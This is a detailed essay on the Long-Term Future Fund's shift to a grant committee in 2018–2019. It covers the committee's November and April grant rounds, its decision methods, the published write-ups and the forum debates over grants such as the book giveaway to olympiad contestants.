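In a comment on CEA's August update, another reader estimated that $1,655,264 of the $7,372,728 paid out across all the funds, or 22%, had gone to CEA's affiliates. The reader asked what these grants were for and whether the recipients passed the money on, and remarked that in Britain a board would normally vote on such large sums. The person who answered, who did not work directly on EA Funds, mentioned the new management teams and discussed the global health fund's choice of charities in some detail, but did not explain the grants to affiliates.

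The 22% figure is uncertain. The reader said it came from "a very basic look", named only 80,000 Hours and the Swedish group as examples, and did not list the grants. Beckstead's grants to CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Swedish group come to $469,130, so nearly $1.2 million of the reader's total must have come from elsewhere. The share is easier to establish for the two funds Beckstead managed, where these three organisations received about 30% of everything he paid out.

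### A committee takes over

CEA announced Beckstead's departure in August. He hoped his successors would be people who could not make most of their grants through another funder and so could justify giving the funds more attention. He also thought new managers would bring different perspectives and have a chance to build a record as grantmakers.

CEA looked for people who were widely respected in the community, had some experience of funding relevant organisations on a moderate scale, and had time to make grants about twice a year or more. It planned to try a committee for each fund. It was also considering "Junior Funds" for managers with less experience or less mainstream views. These funds would close if they did not attract enough donations within a year.

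Each fund's page now showed its balance from CEA's accounts at the end of the previous month, and CEA was working on automatic quarterly reminders to managers about how much they had to spend. CEA still kept the money in cash, because investing it would have complicated the accounts.

On 27 October the Centre for Effective Altruism named Matt Fallshaw as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. Fallshaw had co-founded the company Bellroy and founded Trike Apps. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation.

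The EA Community Fund became the EA Meta Fund, with its own committee led by Luke Ding, who had given millions of dollars to effective altruist organisations. Wage sat on both this committee and the Long-Term Future Fund's, and Beckstead advised both.

CEA also expected a team to hear about projects through a wider range of contacts than one manager had. It thought the greatest risk was that members would work badly together or fail to agree, so each team devised its own way of making decisions. CEA described the arrangement as a pilot and planned to compare the teams' methods after the June 2019 round. It said it expected to make grants at least twice a year whatever the review found.

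Hassenfeld continued to run the global health fund alone, as "something of a control group". The comparison could not show much, because he could always fall back on GiveWell's recommended charities. Any difference between his results and the Long-Term Future Fund's might have come from the field rather than the number of managers.

One commenter welcomed the new teams but thought CEA should acknowledge that community members had foreseen the problems long before. CEA replied that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree". In 2021 Kerry Vaughan, who had worked for CEA in 2018, wrote under Gaensbauer's post that the problem would have taken much longer to address without it. The post seems to have played a smaller role than that, since CEA had begun looking for new managers two months earlier, when Stanley had already published two criticisms of the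 delays. Gaensbauer probably did more to make CEA explain itself in public than to persuade it to replace Beckstead.

The new committee met its first deadline, and EA Funds dated the payment 30 November. Larks, who published an annual comparison of AI safety organisations for donors, was still sceptical that December. Larks assumed that the old managers had come across plenty of possible grants in their work, and argued that they would have made those grants if the fund had really been more willing than Open Philanthropy to take a chance on projects. Larks thought that adding managers might turn up more uncontroversial ideas but would not make the fund more willing to take risks.

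Beckstead had spent so little time on proposals that he had probably seen fewer good ones than Larks supposed. But a new committee might be just as cautious about untested projects. The November round could not settle this, because the five managers were also short of time and did not spend all the money available.

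## November 2018 to April 2019: how the new team chose grants and explained them

The new committee's first round, in November 2018, was small. The managers granted $95,500 of the about $120,000 they had to spend. Slightly more than half went to two organisations that already had other funders. MIRI received $40,000, and Ought, a nonprofit that tries to put ideas from AI alignment to practical use, received $10,000. The rest went to an AI summer school ($21,000), Ozzie Gooen's online forecasting community ($20,000) and a meeting on AI safety organised by Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco ($4,500).

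According to EA Funds, the managers hurried to finish before the end-of-year season, when many people decide where to donate. They explained the grants as a group, and *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) lists all five as authors. They also estimated that with four rounds a year they could usefully give away roughly $800,000 to smaller projects, or $2 million if they included established organisations, according to a summary of the EA Funds report.

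### Twenty-three recommendations

The April 2019 round was almost ten times larger. The fund received almost 100 applications, some of them in the extra two weeks that followed the unexpected donation. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The manager keenest on a grant usually explained it, if they had time.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Write-up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | $150,000 | General support | Habryka |
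| Anthony Aguirre | $70,000 | Expanding Metaculus, a website where people forecast events | Habryka |
| Ozzie Gooen | $70,000 | Forecasting software | Habryka |
| Vyacheslav Matyuhin | $50,000 | A community centre in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists | Habryka |
| MIRI | $50,000 | General support | Habryka |
| Ought | $50,000 | General support | Wage |
| Lucius Caviola | $50,000 | Postdoctoral research at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism | Wage |
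| Shahar Avin | $40,000 | Role-playing exercises about AI strategy, and a research assistant | Wage |
| Robert Miles | $39,000 | Videos on AI alignment | Habryka |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Doctoral research on AI alignment | Habryka |
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000 | Independent research on AI forecasting and strategy | Habryka |
| Eli Tyre | $30,000 | Various rationality and community projects | Habryka |
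| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Lessons for AI safety from biology and complex systems | Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Proving what particular AI systems can and cannot represent | Zhu |
| David Girardo | $30,000 | Mathematical research on abstraction and values | Zhu |
| Mikhail Yagudin | $28,000 | Copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics olympiad medallists | Habryka |
| Jacob L. | $27,000 | A forecasting service for researchers on existential risk | Habryka |
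| Tessa Alexanian | $26,250 | A one-day meeting on biosecurity | Wage |
| Johannes Heidecke | $25,000 | AI Safety Camp, where new researchers work on projects in teams | Habryka |
| Connor Flexman | $20,000 | Independent research with John Salvatier | Habryka |
| Lauren Lee | $20,000 | Work on burnout and productivity | Habryka |
| Alex Lintz | $17,900 | A careers workshop on AI governance | Toner |
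| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Study before a doctorate in machine learning | Habryka |
| Total | $923,150 | | |

Habryka wrote 15 of the explanations, for grants worth $649,000, or 70% of the money. Wage wrote four, Zhu three, Toner one, and Fallshaw, the chair, none.

Larks had doubted that adding managers would make the fund more willing to take chances. One commenter on the EA Forum tested this by counting the recommendations that neither individual donors nor a large funder like Open Philanthropy would have found. The commenter counted all but CFAR, MIRI and Ought, which left 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, or 73% of the money. The figure therefore measures how much went to individuals and small projects, not whether somebody else would have funded them. Jacob L. had already received money for the same project from EA Grants and BERI, and EA Grants had considered funding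 AI Safety Camp. Private donors later covered the two recommendations that CEA did not pay for.

This was still a large change from Beckstead's last round of grants from the fund, when he gave all the money to four organisations that most donors already knew. Larks seems to have been wrong about the committee's willingness to take risks, at least when the committee had more time and money than in November.

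Habryka thought the fund could have used still more money. It expected to receive about $1.6 million a year, and he thought there was a 50% chance that it could make good use of another $1.5 million. He expected these extra grants to be at most 20% less valuable than the weakest ones the managers were already making.

### Two ways of adding up five opinions

A commenter on the EA Forum worried that readers might think one person had chosen the grants, and asked how the managers had reviewed them. Habryka explained that they began by scoring the applications:

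1. They put every application in a spreadsheet, with a column for each manager and for the fund's two advisers, Beckstead and Vollmer.
2. Each person reviewed the applications mostly alone and gave them scores from −5 to +5, abstaining where there was a conflict of interest.
3. In a series of video calls, they discussed every application that at least one person supported. They agreed on further checks, such as interviewing applicants or contacting references, and discussed the findings in the next call.
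4. Between calls, Habryka talked to applicants and to other managers individually. The managers disagreed about some quite general matters, including whether certain approaches could work at all and how much to give to individuals.
5. People changed their scores as they learned more. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

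Some managers were unhappy with this. Habryka thought it relied too much on consensus, because many of the applications with the highest totals were ones everybody found vaguely good and nobody was excited about.

For example, if all five managers give a project +1, its total is 5, comfortably above the level that most successful applications reached. If another project gets +5 from one manager who knows the subject well, −1 from three who find it odd, and 0 from the fifth, its total is 2. A fund that exists to find projects other funders overlook may well prefer the second project.

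About halfway through their month of review, the managers therefore tried allocating money instead. In a new spreadsheet, each manager proposed one set of grants worth 15% of the budget and another worth 45%. Managers could make the grants in their 15% set largely at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed one. The group then added grants from the 45% sets until the money ran out.

With a budget of $1 million, each manager can direct $150,000 to favourites and propose another $450,000 of grants. If the five lists of favourites do not overlap and nobody uses a veto, they account for $750,000. The remaining $250,000 goes to grants from the longer lists, which contain up to $2.25 million of proposals. Habryka did not explain how the managers chose among these, but grants on several lists would be an obvious choice.

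Under this system, the manager who gave the odd project +5 can fund it without persuading anyone. The project that everybody rated +1 may not be among anyone's favourites, and would then have to compete for the last quarter of the budget. The veto addresses Beckstead's earlier worry about damage to the field by letting a manager stop a project they think will do harm. They can still let a project go ahead if they merely think it will fail.

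The choice of method made little difference to the grants. When the managers compared the results, allocation had added one grant and removed another, and they used the allocation result. The two lists were probably so similar because the managers had already spent weeks discussing the applications and changing each other's minds, so a fairer test would have used each method from the start.

Habryka's 15 write-ups covered $649,000 of grants, far more than his 15% share under the allocation rule. If the budget was about the $923,150 that the managers recommended, his share was around $138,000, which was less than the CFAR grant alone. Most of the grants he explained must have had support from other managers too, although readers mainly saw Habryka's reasons.

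### Why applications failed

More than three quarters of applicants received no grant. When asked for his usual reasons for rejecting applications, Habryka first cited a lack of time. Some plans looked good, but he could not judge the applicant without much more work. Other projects would probably go well but carried risks that the applicant had not considered, and explaining these would also have taken too long. Some applicants seemed to have sent the same proposal to many funders with little thought for this one. He could not understand some plans, and expected others to fail because the applicant had a weak record or wanted to achieve something very ambitious with very few resources.

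The managers also turned down some people because they had asked for less than the fund's minimum of $10,000. Habryka defended this with a rough estimate of what CEA spent on each grant. He assumed that the work occupied one and a half people, each of whom could have earned $150,000 elsewhere. He added 30% tax on a CEA salary of $60,000:

($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year.

CEA made fewer than 100 such grants a year, so he put the average cost at $2,000 to $3,000. He guessed that one more grant would cost about half that.

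One commenter objected to counting all of somebody's forgone earnings as a loss, and suggested a formula that gave $112,500 instead. But the minimum was hard to defend even on Habryka's figures. Another commenter pointed out that a $5,000 grant might do $50,000 worth of good, which would easily justify $2,000 of administration. The managers could have added a fixed $2,000 to the cost of every grant and judged small requests on their merits. A strict minimum also encouraged people to ask for more than they needed. The fund's own record was further evidence against a minimum. In November the committee had given $4,500 to the AI safety meeting, and in April Habryka wrote that he was happy with how that grant had turned out.

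### Reasons that readers could argue with

Habryka began his write-ups by complaining that, in his experience, other funders rarely told people why they had won or lost a grant. He wanted to give the real reasons for his decisions, his main doubts and the general beliefs he had relied on, so that people could predict what he would support in future. He acknowledged that for some grants he had left out arguments that would have been easier to defend in public, and had instead given the ones that persuaded him.

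Readers of the report on the EA Funds site could therefore see how weak some of the evidence was. Habryka was least confident about the grant to Lummis, whom he did not know well. He had heard good things about Lummis but had not looked into them, and he accepted doing less checking because the grant was the smallest in the round and unlikely to do harm. He had read only a little of McCaslin's research. He supported her mainly because she had just left a research organisation and he thought good researchers needed time to find the right place without worrying about money. If she applied again in six months to continue working alone, he would want to read much more of her research.

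Habryka was similarly direct about his doubts. Aguirre had asked for $150,000 for Metaculus and received $70,000, because nobody worked on the site full-time and Habryka thought it would struggle unless someone did. He expected to support the full amount if Metaculus found a good person for the job. He warned that Gooen might have trouble attracting users, as he had with an earlier product called Guesstimate. For AI Safety Camp, he thought the grant was most likely to go badly wrong through serious conflict between participants. He also passed on concerns from Nicole Ross, who worked on EA Grants, including the risk of sexual harassment at a residential event.

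Few funders publish such things about people they have just decided to support. An applicant could use the Metaculus write-up to work out how to get more money next time, and a donor could later check whether Habryka's fears had come true. One commenter found the report more transparent and informative than a typical one from GiveWell, which is known for explaining its reasoning at length. Another disagreed with some of the grants but thought much better of the fund after reading the report.

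### Alex Turner: a good way of working on a doubtful idea

Turner was in the third year of a doctorate in computer science and supported himself by teaching. He asked for one or more terms of funding so that he could spend more time on alignment. He had been working on "impact measures", which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. His application gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without a limit, it might turn everything it could reach into paperclips, but with a good impact measure it would make a few thousand and stop. The measure he proposed, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve other goals.

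Habryka admired how Turner had entered the field and wanted many more people to enter it the same way. Turner had worked through a series of mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked other people early on what he should study. He had started on open problems before finishing the usual recommended reading. He published his ideas clearly, sought criticism and soon made original contributions, some of which led to work with DeepMind's safety team.

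But he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he considered the central problems of alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He also thought the work might do harm by drawing attention away from better approaches and introducing philosophical assumptions he found dubious. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's research direction.

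Other researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about the work. He wrote that without their enthusiasm he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large. He did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own opinion of the work.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to fund a student. The habits Habryka described would still be useful if Turner changed topics, and $30,000 was a fairly cheap way to find out how far he could go. Donors could read Turner's posts and judge his working methods, but Habryka named none of the researchers whose support had been necessary, so donors had to take the decisive evidence on trust.

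### MIRI: high praise and $50,000

Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future. He compared its aim to the work of Turing, Shannon and von Neumann, who created basic theories that later made whole fields possible. He thought people might need a similar theory of intelligent agents to build a very capable AI safely. As evidence of progress, he cited a MIRI algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. He was not sure this result would be useful, but it had surprised him and made him less pessimistic about MIRI's methods.

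He also trusted MIRI's staff because they had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status, which he took as a sign of integrity. This made him willing to support projects of theirs that he did not understand. He also mentioned MIRI's other backers, including Open Philanthropy, BERI and Jaan Tallinn. Beckstead had handled Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI and now advised the committee, so Open Philanthropy's support was not fully independent of opinions the managers were already hearing, which weakens this last argument.

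Despite this praise, Habryka recommended only $50,000 for MIRI, about a tenth of what Beckstead had given it the previous summer. MIRI was in good financial shape, so he thought an extra dollar would do less there than elsewhere. He would have approached the decision very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give each year.

He had doubts about this conclusion. Funders in effective altruism usually look for a group that cannot do its work without more money, and move on once it has enough. Habryka suspected that this was a mistake if a few projects are far more valuable than the rest. He thought that the good done by an extra dollar depended largely on an organisation's choice of problem, core staff and general approach, which stay much the same as it grows. Suppose MIRI's early work did ten times as much good per dollar as a typical small project, and a bigger budget has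 since reduced the value of an extra dollar by 80%. An extra dollar for MIRI would still do twice as much good as one for the typical project.

Habryka noted, however, that the argument works only if funders can tell which projects are exceptional, and he had little confidence that he could. Supporting many kinds of organisation helps funders learn which approaches work. Too much money can also harm the recipient, which may hire too quickly, lose focus or attract people who are mainly interested in the money. He ended up "confused" about how much more to give MIRI and promised to think about it before the next round.

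The size of a grant therefore told donors little about how highly the managers rated an organisation. A donor who agreed with Habryka about MIRI and found his argument about exceptional projects convincing had a reason to give to MIRI directly.

### CFAR: serious doubts and $150,000

CFAR received three times as much as MIRI, although Habryka had far more doubts about it. He valued its introductory workshops because he thought they had made some people who already worked on existential risk more effective, brought others from the edges of the community into close contact with it and, above all, taught people to reason well together. One example was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Habryka thought this shared approach might account for most of the value of the effective altruism and rationality communities. The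 arguments about AI risk were hard to test by experiment, and he believed they could spread only once there was a group of people who were good at assessing such arguments.

However, he was not sure CFAR could keep this up. All its founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he expected organisations to get much worse when that happened. He had thought the executive director, Anna Salamon, was also much less involved, but became unsure after talking to her. The remaining staff seemed uninterested in running more introductory workshops or improving them, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. Habryka also thought the current team cared more about personal productivity than about finding the truth, which was the part he valued.

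Habryka recommended the grant mainly because CFAR urgently needed money. It had cancelled its autumn fundraiser after what it considered significant mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up. CFAR did not want to ask the community for donations until it had investigated and published a statement. Habryka thought this was right and did not want CFAR to suffer for it. Without a grant, CFAR might have to lay off much of its staff or take some other irreversible step. He believed $150,000 would prevent this until the next round, when he would know more. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong, which he ran.

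This also explains why MIRI got less. Habryka was estimating how much difference the money would make, and MIRI could easily manage without it.

### Why the money had no conditions

A commenter on the EA Forum asked why Habryka had recommended such a large unrestricted grant to CFAR despite his concerns. They suggested that a smaller grant might push CFAR towards covering its core costs from workshop fees, and that the fund would learn very little from "business-as-usual". A CFAR donor did not want it to rely on fees, because it could then no longer offer free places to influential AI researchers. The first commenter agreed that CFAR need not always rely on fees, but thought it should be able to in a bad year. Another critic wanted the fund to insist on staff cuts.

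Habryka considered attaching conditions to the grant for quite a while, but decided against it because he did not know in enough detail how CFAR worked, and changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons. Conditions may also lead an organisation to do the minimum required and be less open with its funder. He preferred to give the money without conditions and explain what would make him support CFAR again.

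He planned to speak to most of CFAR's staff over the following weeks. He might then recommend more money if CFAR made certain changes, decide that it needed nothing more from the fund, or conclude that its existing plans were good. So he was open to setting conditions, as long as he understood an organisation well enough to choose useful ones.

This is a good argument for a short-term grant. A badly chosen condition could have forced CFAR to reorganise on the advice of someone who admitted he did not yet understand its problems. CFAR still faced pressure, because everyone there could read what Habryka disliked and knew he would look again within months.

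Habryka's other argument was less convincing. He told the commenter that whatever had made CFAR valuable in the past "did not break" and so would keep producing the same kind of value. But he had just written that the people responsible for much of that value had left, and that their successors were less interested in the workshops. When the commenter questioned this, Habryka accepted that his eventual opinion of CFAR would depend on whether its old strengths remained. The grant was better justified as a way to keep CFAR going while he found out.

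### A few sentences from the other managers

Wage explained the $40,000 grant to Avin in two sentences. The grant would help Avin hire a research assistant and cover other research costs, and Wage thought well of Avin's past work and had heard recommendations from several trusted people. Wage justified Caviola's $50,000 grant by citing an unnamed academic's "positive impression", but did explain that the EA Meta Fund was sharing the cost because part of the research suited that fund better. Toner gave the careers workshop only a short paragraph, which was enough for a small grant with an obvious purpose.

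Zhu described the ideas behind three research projects in more detail, then gave almost the same reasons for funding each one. Zhu considered the research directions promising and reported learning a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the researcher. Researchers at MIRI would assess the results. Srinivasan, one of the three researchers, was a former business partner of Zhu's. Zhu mentioned no doubts in these write-ups, though the research was at least as speculative as Turner's.

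Donors got little explanation for the size of the April grant to Ought because Wage's write-up was so short. In November the committee had given Ought $10,000 and explained that the amount was small because Ought was short of people to hire, not money. In April Wage repeated this explanation for a grant of $50,000, adding only that Ought wanted to depend less on its two main funders. A commenter asked why $15,000 would not have been enough. Habryka, who had been less involved in this grant than in almost any other, could only refer the question to Wage.

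EA Funds attributed the differences in length to how much time each manager had. A short explanation does not mean that a grant was weak, but readers learned a great deal about what Habryka believed and very little about what the other four managers believed. As a result, they had far more to criticise in his grants than in the others.

### What unsuccessful applicants heard

Habryka did not want to name rejected applicants without their permission. He offered public feedback to any applicant who asked for it in the EA Forum thread, and chose about seven to receive private comments first. Some of them then agreed to publish his comments.

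One was Greg Colbourn, who ran the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people working on effective altruist projects could live very cheaply or for free. Each resident cost the hotel about $7,500 a year. Habryka liked the idea of a safety net for people who wanted to take risks, and he thought the community should reward somebody for acting on a plan that others had only talked about. But he considered the hotel more likely to do harm than most of the projects he had recommended. He thought its residents might be young and easy to manipulate, or might become isolated and hostile to the rest of the community. Colbourn did not seem to want to manage it for long, and Habryka thought the team had been too eager for press coverage.

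Colbourn replied that they had never sought press coverage. *The Economist* had approached them and published an article against their wishes, and a reporter from *The Times* had booked a phone call and then arrived at the door with a photographer. They had since refused about 20 requests. He added that residents were 28 on average and that he could not hire a manager without secure funding. Habryka accepted that his point about the press was "mostly false". He now favoured paying the hotel's costs for a year and expected to recommend a grant in the next round.

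This exchange is a strong argument for giving feedback, and for giving it earlier. Habryka held a mistaken belief about an applicant that one email could correct, but Colbourn had no chance to do so until the round was over.

Feedback could not settle deeper disagreements with applicants. David Denkenberger of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had applied for money to research how to cope without electricity after a solar storm, a nuclear attack or a computer virus. His model gave more than 95% confidence that such work was a better use of money than further AI safety work. Habryka found ALLFED's research decent, but thought the whole area less important than others he funded. He also objected that ALLFED focused on food shortages without first showing that they were the most likely cause of collapse. He disliked its base in Alaska and its partly remote team,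 and mentioned bad experiences with some of its members.

Denkenberger defended remote work and asked to hear about the bad experiences in private. He also reported that eight researchers' estimates of the value of preparing for food disasters differed by a factor of nearly 10,000. He saw this as a reason to take the subject seriously, since even the lowest estimate put preparation roughly level with AI safety. But a range that wide suggests that his own 95% depended heavily on who had chosen the inputs.

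Jeffrey Ladish had asked for five months' funding to study whether a project to help civilisation recover from collapse would be worthwhile. Habryka doubted that collapse was both likely and preventable. He listed the questions that might change his mind, including whether any disaster could kill more than 90% of people without killing everyone, and whether a civilisation that recovered would be any safer than ours. He had grown more positive about Ladish after several conversations, but not enough to recommend the grant.

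Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject anyway. He thought that several kinds of collapse were plausible within a century, but that most would be temporary, with full recovery taking from a few decades to a couple of hundred years. He moved on to other risks because he thought governments were best placed to prepare and he lacked the skills and resources for a project on that scale. His conclusion fits Habryka's doubts about building an organisation for the purpose. It also suggests that the study was worth funding, because Ladish had written in his application that a negative answer could stop people from wasting effort, and he reached one in less than half the time he had asked for.

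### GCRI's case for outside reviewers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, received the most puzzling feedback, because Habryka had supported its application. Neither he nor any other manager had read its papers before the round. He then read about six and was pleasantly surprised, especially by one that estimated the probability of nuclear war. He hesitated to support GCRI more strongly because he thought it wrote mainly for policymakers, and he did not expect this to advance the field's understanding of global catastrophes much. He added that he was not an expert on policy.

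GCRI replied that it also wrote for researchers, private companies and the effective altruism community. The nuclear paper addressed policymakers partly at its sponsor's request. If GCRI had known its audience would matter so much, it could have explained this in the application, so it suggested letting applicants answer questions before the managers decided. It had always wanted to work on the broad questions that interested Habryka, but funders had almost always paid for narrower research on particular risks.

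It also proposed peer review, which scientific funders commonly use. Outside reviewers could cover subjects that the five managers did not know and reduce their workload, and GCRI offered to review some proposals itself. It warned that specialists tend to prefer work in their own field, which could count against interdisciplinary research like its own.

Habryka agreed that much of the best work crosses disciplines and that the community had too few people who could assess it. He saw the public feedback as part of an ongoing exchange, since GCRI could apply again within months and the managers would take its reply into account. He did not take up the offer of reviewers.

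He also pointed out that he had only one of five votes. He had been in favour, so GCRI would have learned more from the other managers' doubts, but he was the one with time to write. GCRI had therefore answered his objections carefully without finding out why the fund had turned it down.

Peer review would have helped most with applications like this one, where no manager already knew the research. But the field was so small that many qualified reviewers would have known the applicants or been competing with them for the same money, and the managers would have needed time to find reviewers and judge their advice. An easier improvement would have been for each manager to add a sentence for the applicant beside any low score in the scoring spreadsheet.

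## April 2019: objections to the book giveaway and other unusual grants

Some of the sharpest criticism on the EA Forum of the April round concerned three recommendations that together made up 9% of the money: $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction, $20,000 for former CFAR instructor Lauren Lee, and $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a novel of about 2,000 pages that is free to read online. Its Harry has had a scientific education and investigates magic by experiment. Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give printed sets to contestants at two mathematics competitions for school students: the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv, with about 200 contestants, and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg, with about 450. The organisers would hand out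 the books as prizes. The $28,000 grant came to about $43 per person for a set of four hardbacks.

### Habryka's three-part case for the books

In his write-up, which EA Funds also published, Habryka asked how the novel affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants were the right audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

He wrote that many leading people in the community, including some of the round's grantees and grantmakers, had joined because of the novel or credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. He also thought the book taught scientific thinking unusually well. Its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and give up ideas that fail, and a careful reader can use the same methods to work out parts of the story in advance. The characters discuss real findings about probability, genetics and errors of judgement because these matter to the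 plot.

Habryka thought the contestants were promising because the competitions select strongly for intelligence, and because people of that age have not yet made decisions such as which university to attend. He had visited events run by SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted students, and found the students altruistic and keen to improve their thinking. He did not want anyone to put social pressure on minors, and expected the olympiads' organisers to know how to protect them. When a commenter asked why he favoured mathematics over science or engineering, he said that SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, could take in students whom the book inspired. He also thought mathematical skill was more relevant to AI alignment. Another commenter cited a 2018 paper in which Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times more likely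 to win a Fields Medal than doctoral graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. This supports the choice of competition, although most of the 650 contestants would not win gold there.

The team was the weakest part of the case for the grant. Habryka did not know Yagudin and had heard no strong endorsement of him. He was somewhat reassured by Yagudin's contact with SPARC and with the group behind a Russian edition of the novel, which had distributed more than 7,000 copies. He also thought little could go badly wrong.

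The write-up did not estimate how many contestants the book would influence. If bringing one more capable person into work on AI risk was worth $28,000, roughly what the fund was paying several independent researchers in the same round, the giveaway would break even by doing so for one contestant in 650. Habryka's evidence could not show whether that rate was realistic. He knew of people who had read the novel and joined the community, but to estimate a rate he also needed to know how many had enjoyed it and done nothing further. By his own account, the book had hundreds of thousands of readers.

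### "Evidence and careful analysis"

A commenter named Morgan made the fullest objection. Effective altruists promised to choose causes by "evidence and careful analysis", but Morgan thought this grant merely felt right to the person recommending it. Morgan accepted that the fund took risks, but wanted especially strong reasoning where there was no data. Morgan argued that a newcomer who saw the grant might reasonably conclude that the movement was no more rigorous than other charities, and added that an introduction to effective altruism recommended EA Funds as the obvious place to donate without making clear how risky some of the grants were.

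Habryka replied that this write-up was among his three longest. He thought it would make sense to somebody who knew about community building, even if it did not convince a complete outsider. He believed that grantmakers should back whatever they expect to do the most good, even when they cannot share all their evidence, and that they should then explain as much as they can and look for counterarguments.

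Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that most donors wanted the managers to feel comfortable making risky grants. He also pointed to a warning on the fund's page, which Beckstead had come to regret, that discouraged donors who preferred established organisations. The warning now described the fund fairly well, but Habryka acknowledged that warning about new organisations was not quite the same as warning about risky grants, and he was open to changing it. Morgan was right about this, because a donor could read the whole page without expecting the fund to pay for copies of a novel.

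### Cheaper and more relevant books

Morgan also asked why contestants should receive a novel that had little to do with effective altruism if the aim was to interest them in the movement. *The Life You Can Save*, *Doing Good Better* and *80,000 Hours* were cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If the aim was to teach reasoning, Morgan doubted that olympiad contestants needed help.

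Yagudin thought the organisers would not have accepted those books as prizes. They had read Yudkowsky's novel, and he believed this was largely why they were willing to give out anything. He shared the worry that the novel contained too little about effective altruism, and hoped that a leaflet and the summer programmes would make up for it.

Other people opposed recruiting contestants at all. One commenter wanted them to think independently, and would be happy if some of them went on to find major flaws in effective altruism. Habryka agreed that helping them think better came first, though he saw some value in showing them that a community concerned with the long-term future existed. Another supporter argued that contestants still had plenty to learn, because doing mathematics and thinking clearly about important questions are different skills. The supporter said that many fellow students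 at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done.

Yagudin's reply answers the objection about cheaper books, since the realistic alternative at these events was no book. The other replies made Habryka's case harder to support. His best evidence was that the novel had drawn people into the community. That is weak evidence that it improves anyone's reasoning, because people who enjoy a very long story about scientific thinking may already be good at it.

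### Reputation, and whether to publish such grants

One commenter thought the giveaway carried significant reputational risk. Habryka asked what kind, since the organisers had read the novel and seemed excited about it. Another commenter explained that some people consider it badly written or dislike fan fiction, and might think less of effective altruism after receiving it. Habryka did not expect much harm, because many contestants already knew the book and the copies would have no obvious connection with effective altruism. He thought that at worst some people would come to dislike the novel or CFAR.

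A third critic in the EA Forum discussion was more concerned about the published explanation than about the books. The critic had seen this sort of publicity go wrong before and thought the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all.

Habryka's reply did not really answer this. Yagudin had deliberately not approached the organisers as an effective altruist because of the reputational risks. But a parent or journalist who looked up the prize could read that the people recommending it hoped to change the course of contestants' lives. Keeping the grant secret would have been worse, because donors could not have objected to it. If the organisers did not already know who was paying and why, telling them would have been better protection than silence or a plain cover.

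The first commenter also thought the grant belonged with the EA Meta Fund. Habryka expected much useful work on the long-term future to begin with community building, so he was willing to support good projects that the Meta Fund had passed over. He preferred having two independent teams consider the same applications, as long as they warned each other about possible harms, because he thought a single team would miss too many opportunities.

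### Four volumes or a booklet

Several people thought the full set was too much. One estimated that it weighed about two kilograms and said they would find it a nuisance to receive unasked. Others worried that 2,000 pages would discourage people from starting, and suggested a booklet of the opening chapters instead, with the rest available online.

Habryka put the extra cost of the full set at about $30 a person:

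$30 × 650 = $19,500,

or 70% of the grant. He thought this was worth paying because a full set would feel like a proper prize, and because many people who finished a booklet would not bother to look for the rest. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had only sent a link or lent the first few chapters. But he considered the decision fairly close.

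A supporter of the project suggested dividing the novel into six shorter volumes and giving out the first two or three, with an address for requesting the others. Another commenter proposed printing only the first book and spending the rest of the money on an audio version, but fans had already made one for free. Yagudin had no time to change the plan for Kyiv but promised to consider the suggestions for Saint Petersburg. He explained that $43 a set was an upper limit, and that he now expected the Kyiv sets to cost $34 to $40 and the larger order to be cheaper still. Giving out full sets at one olympiad and the shorter volumes at the other would have been a rough but useful test, since this choice determined how most of the money was spent.

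Morgan's last objection was that Yagudin's group, EA Russia, had made "oral agreements" with the organisers before it had the money. If the group had another source of funds, the grant would free that money for something else. Yagudin said he had worded this badly, and that he had asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor but had promised them nothing. Habryka saw no problem with this and thought there would probably be no books without a grant.

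### The recommendation for Lauren Lee

Lee had been an instructor and researcher at CFAR for two years. She asked for money to spend a year thinking about rationality and testing new projects. She wanted to train people to keep their commitments, help them examine their reasons for working on AI risk, and work with organisations to prevent burnout. Her proposed measures of success included written work, workshop feedback and whether organisations paid for her services.

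Habryka did not know Lee well enough to judge her work on rationality, so he relied on several people he trusted, including Zhu. He also noted that CFAR had never been able to pay high salaries, and he wanted people who left such jobs to have some support while they decided what to do next. He hoped Lee would write up what she had learned so that others could build on it. He would probably not recommend more money without an exciting new project and much clearer evidence of results.

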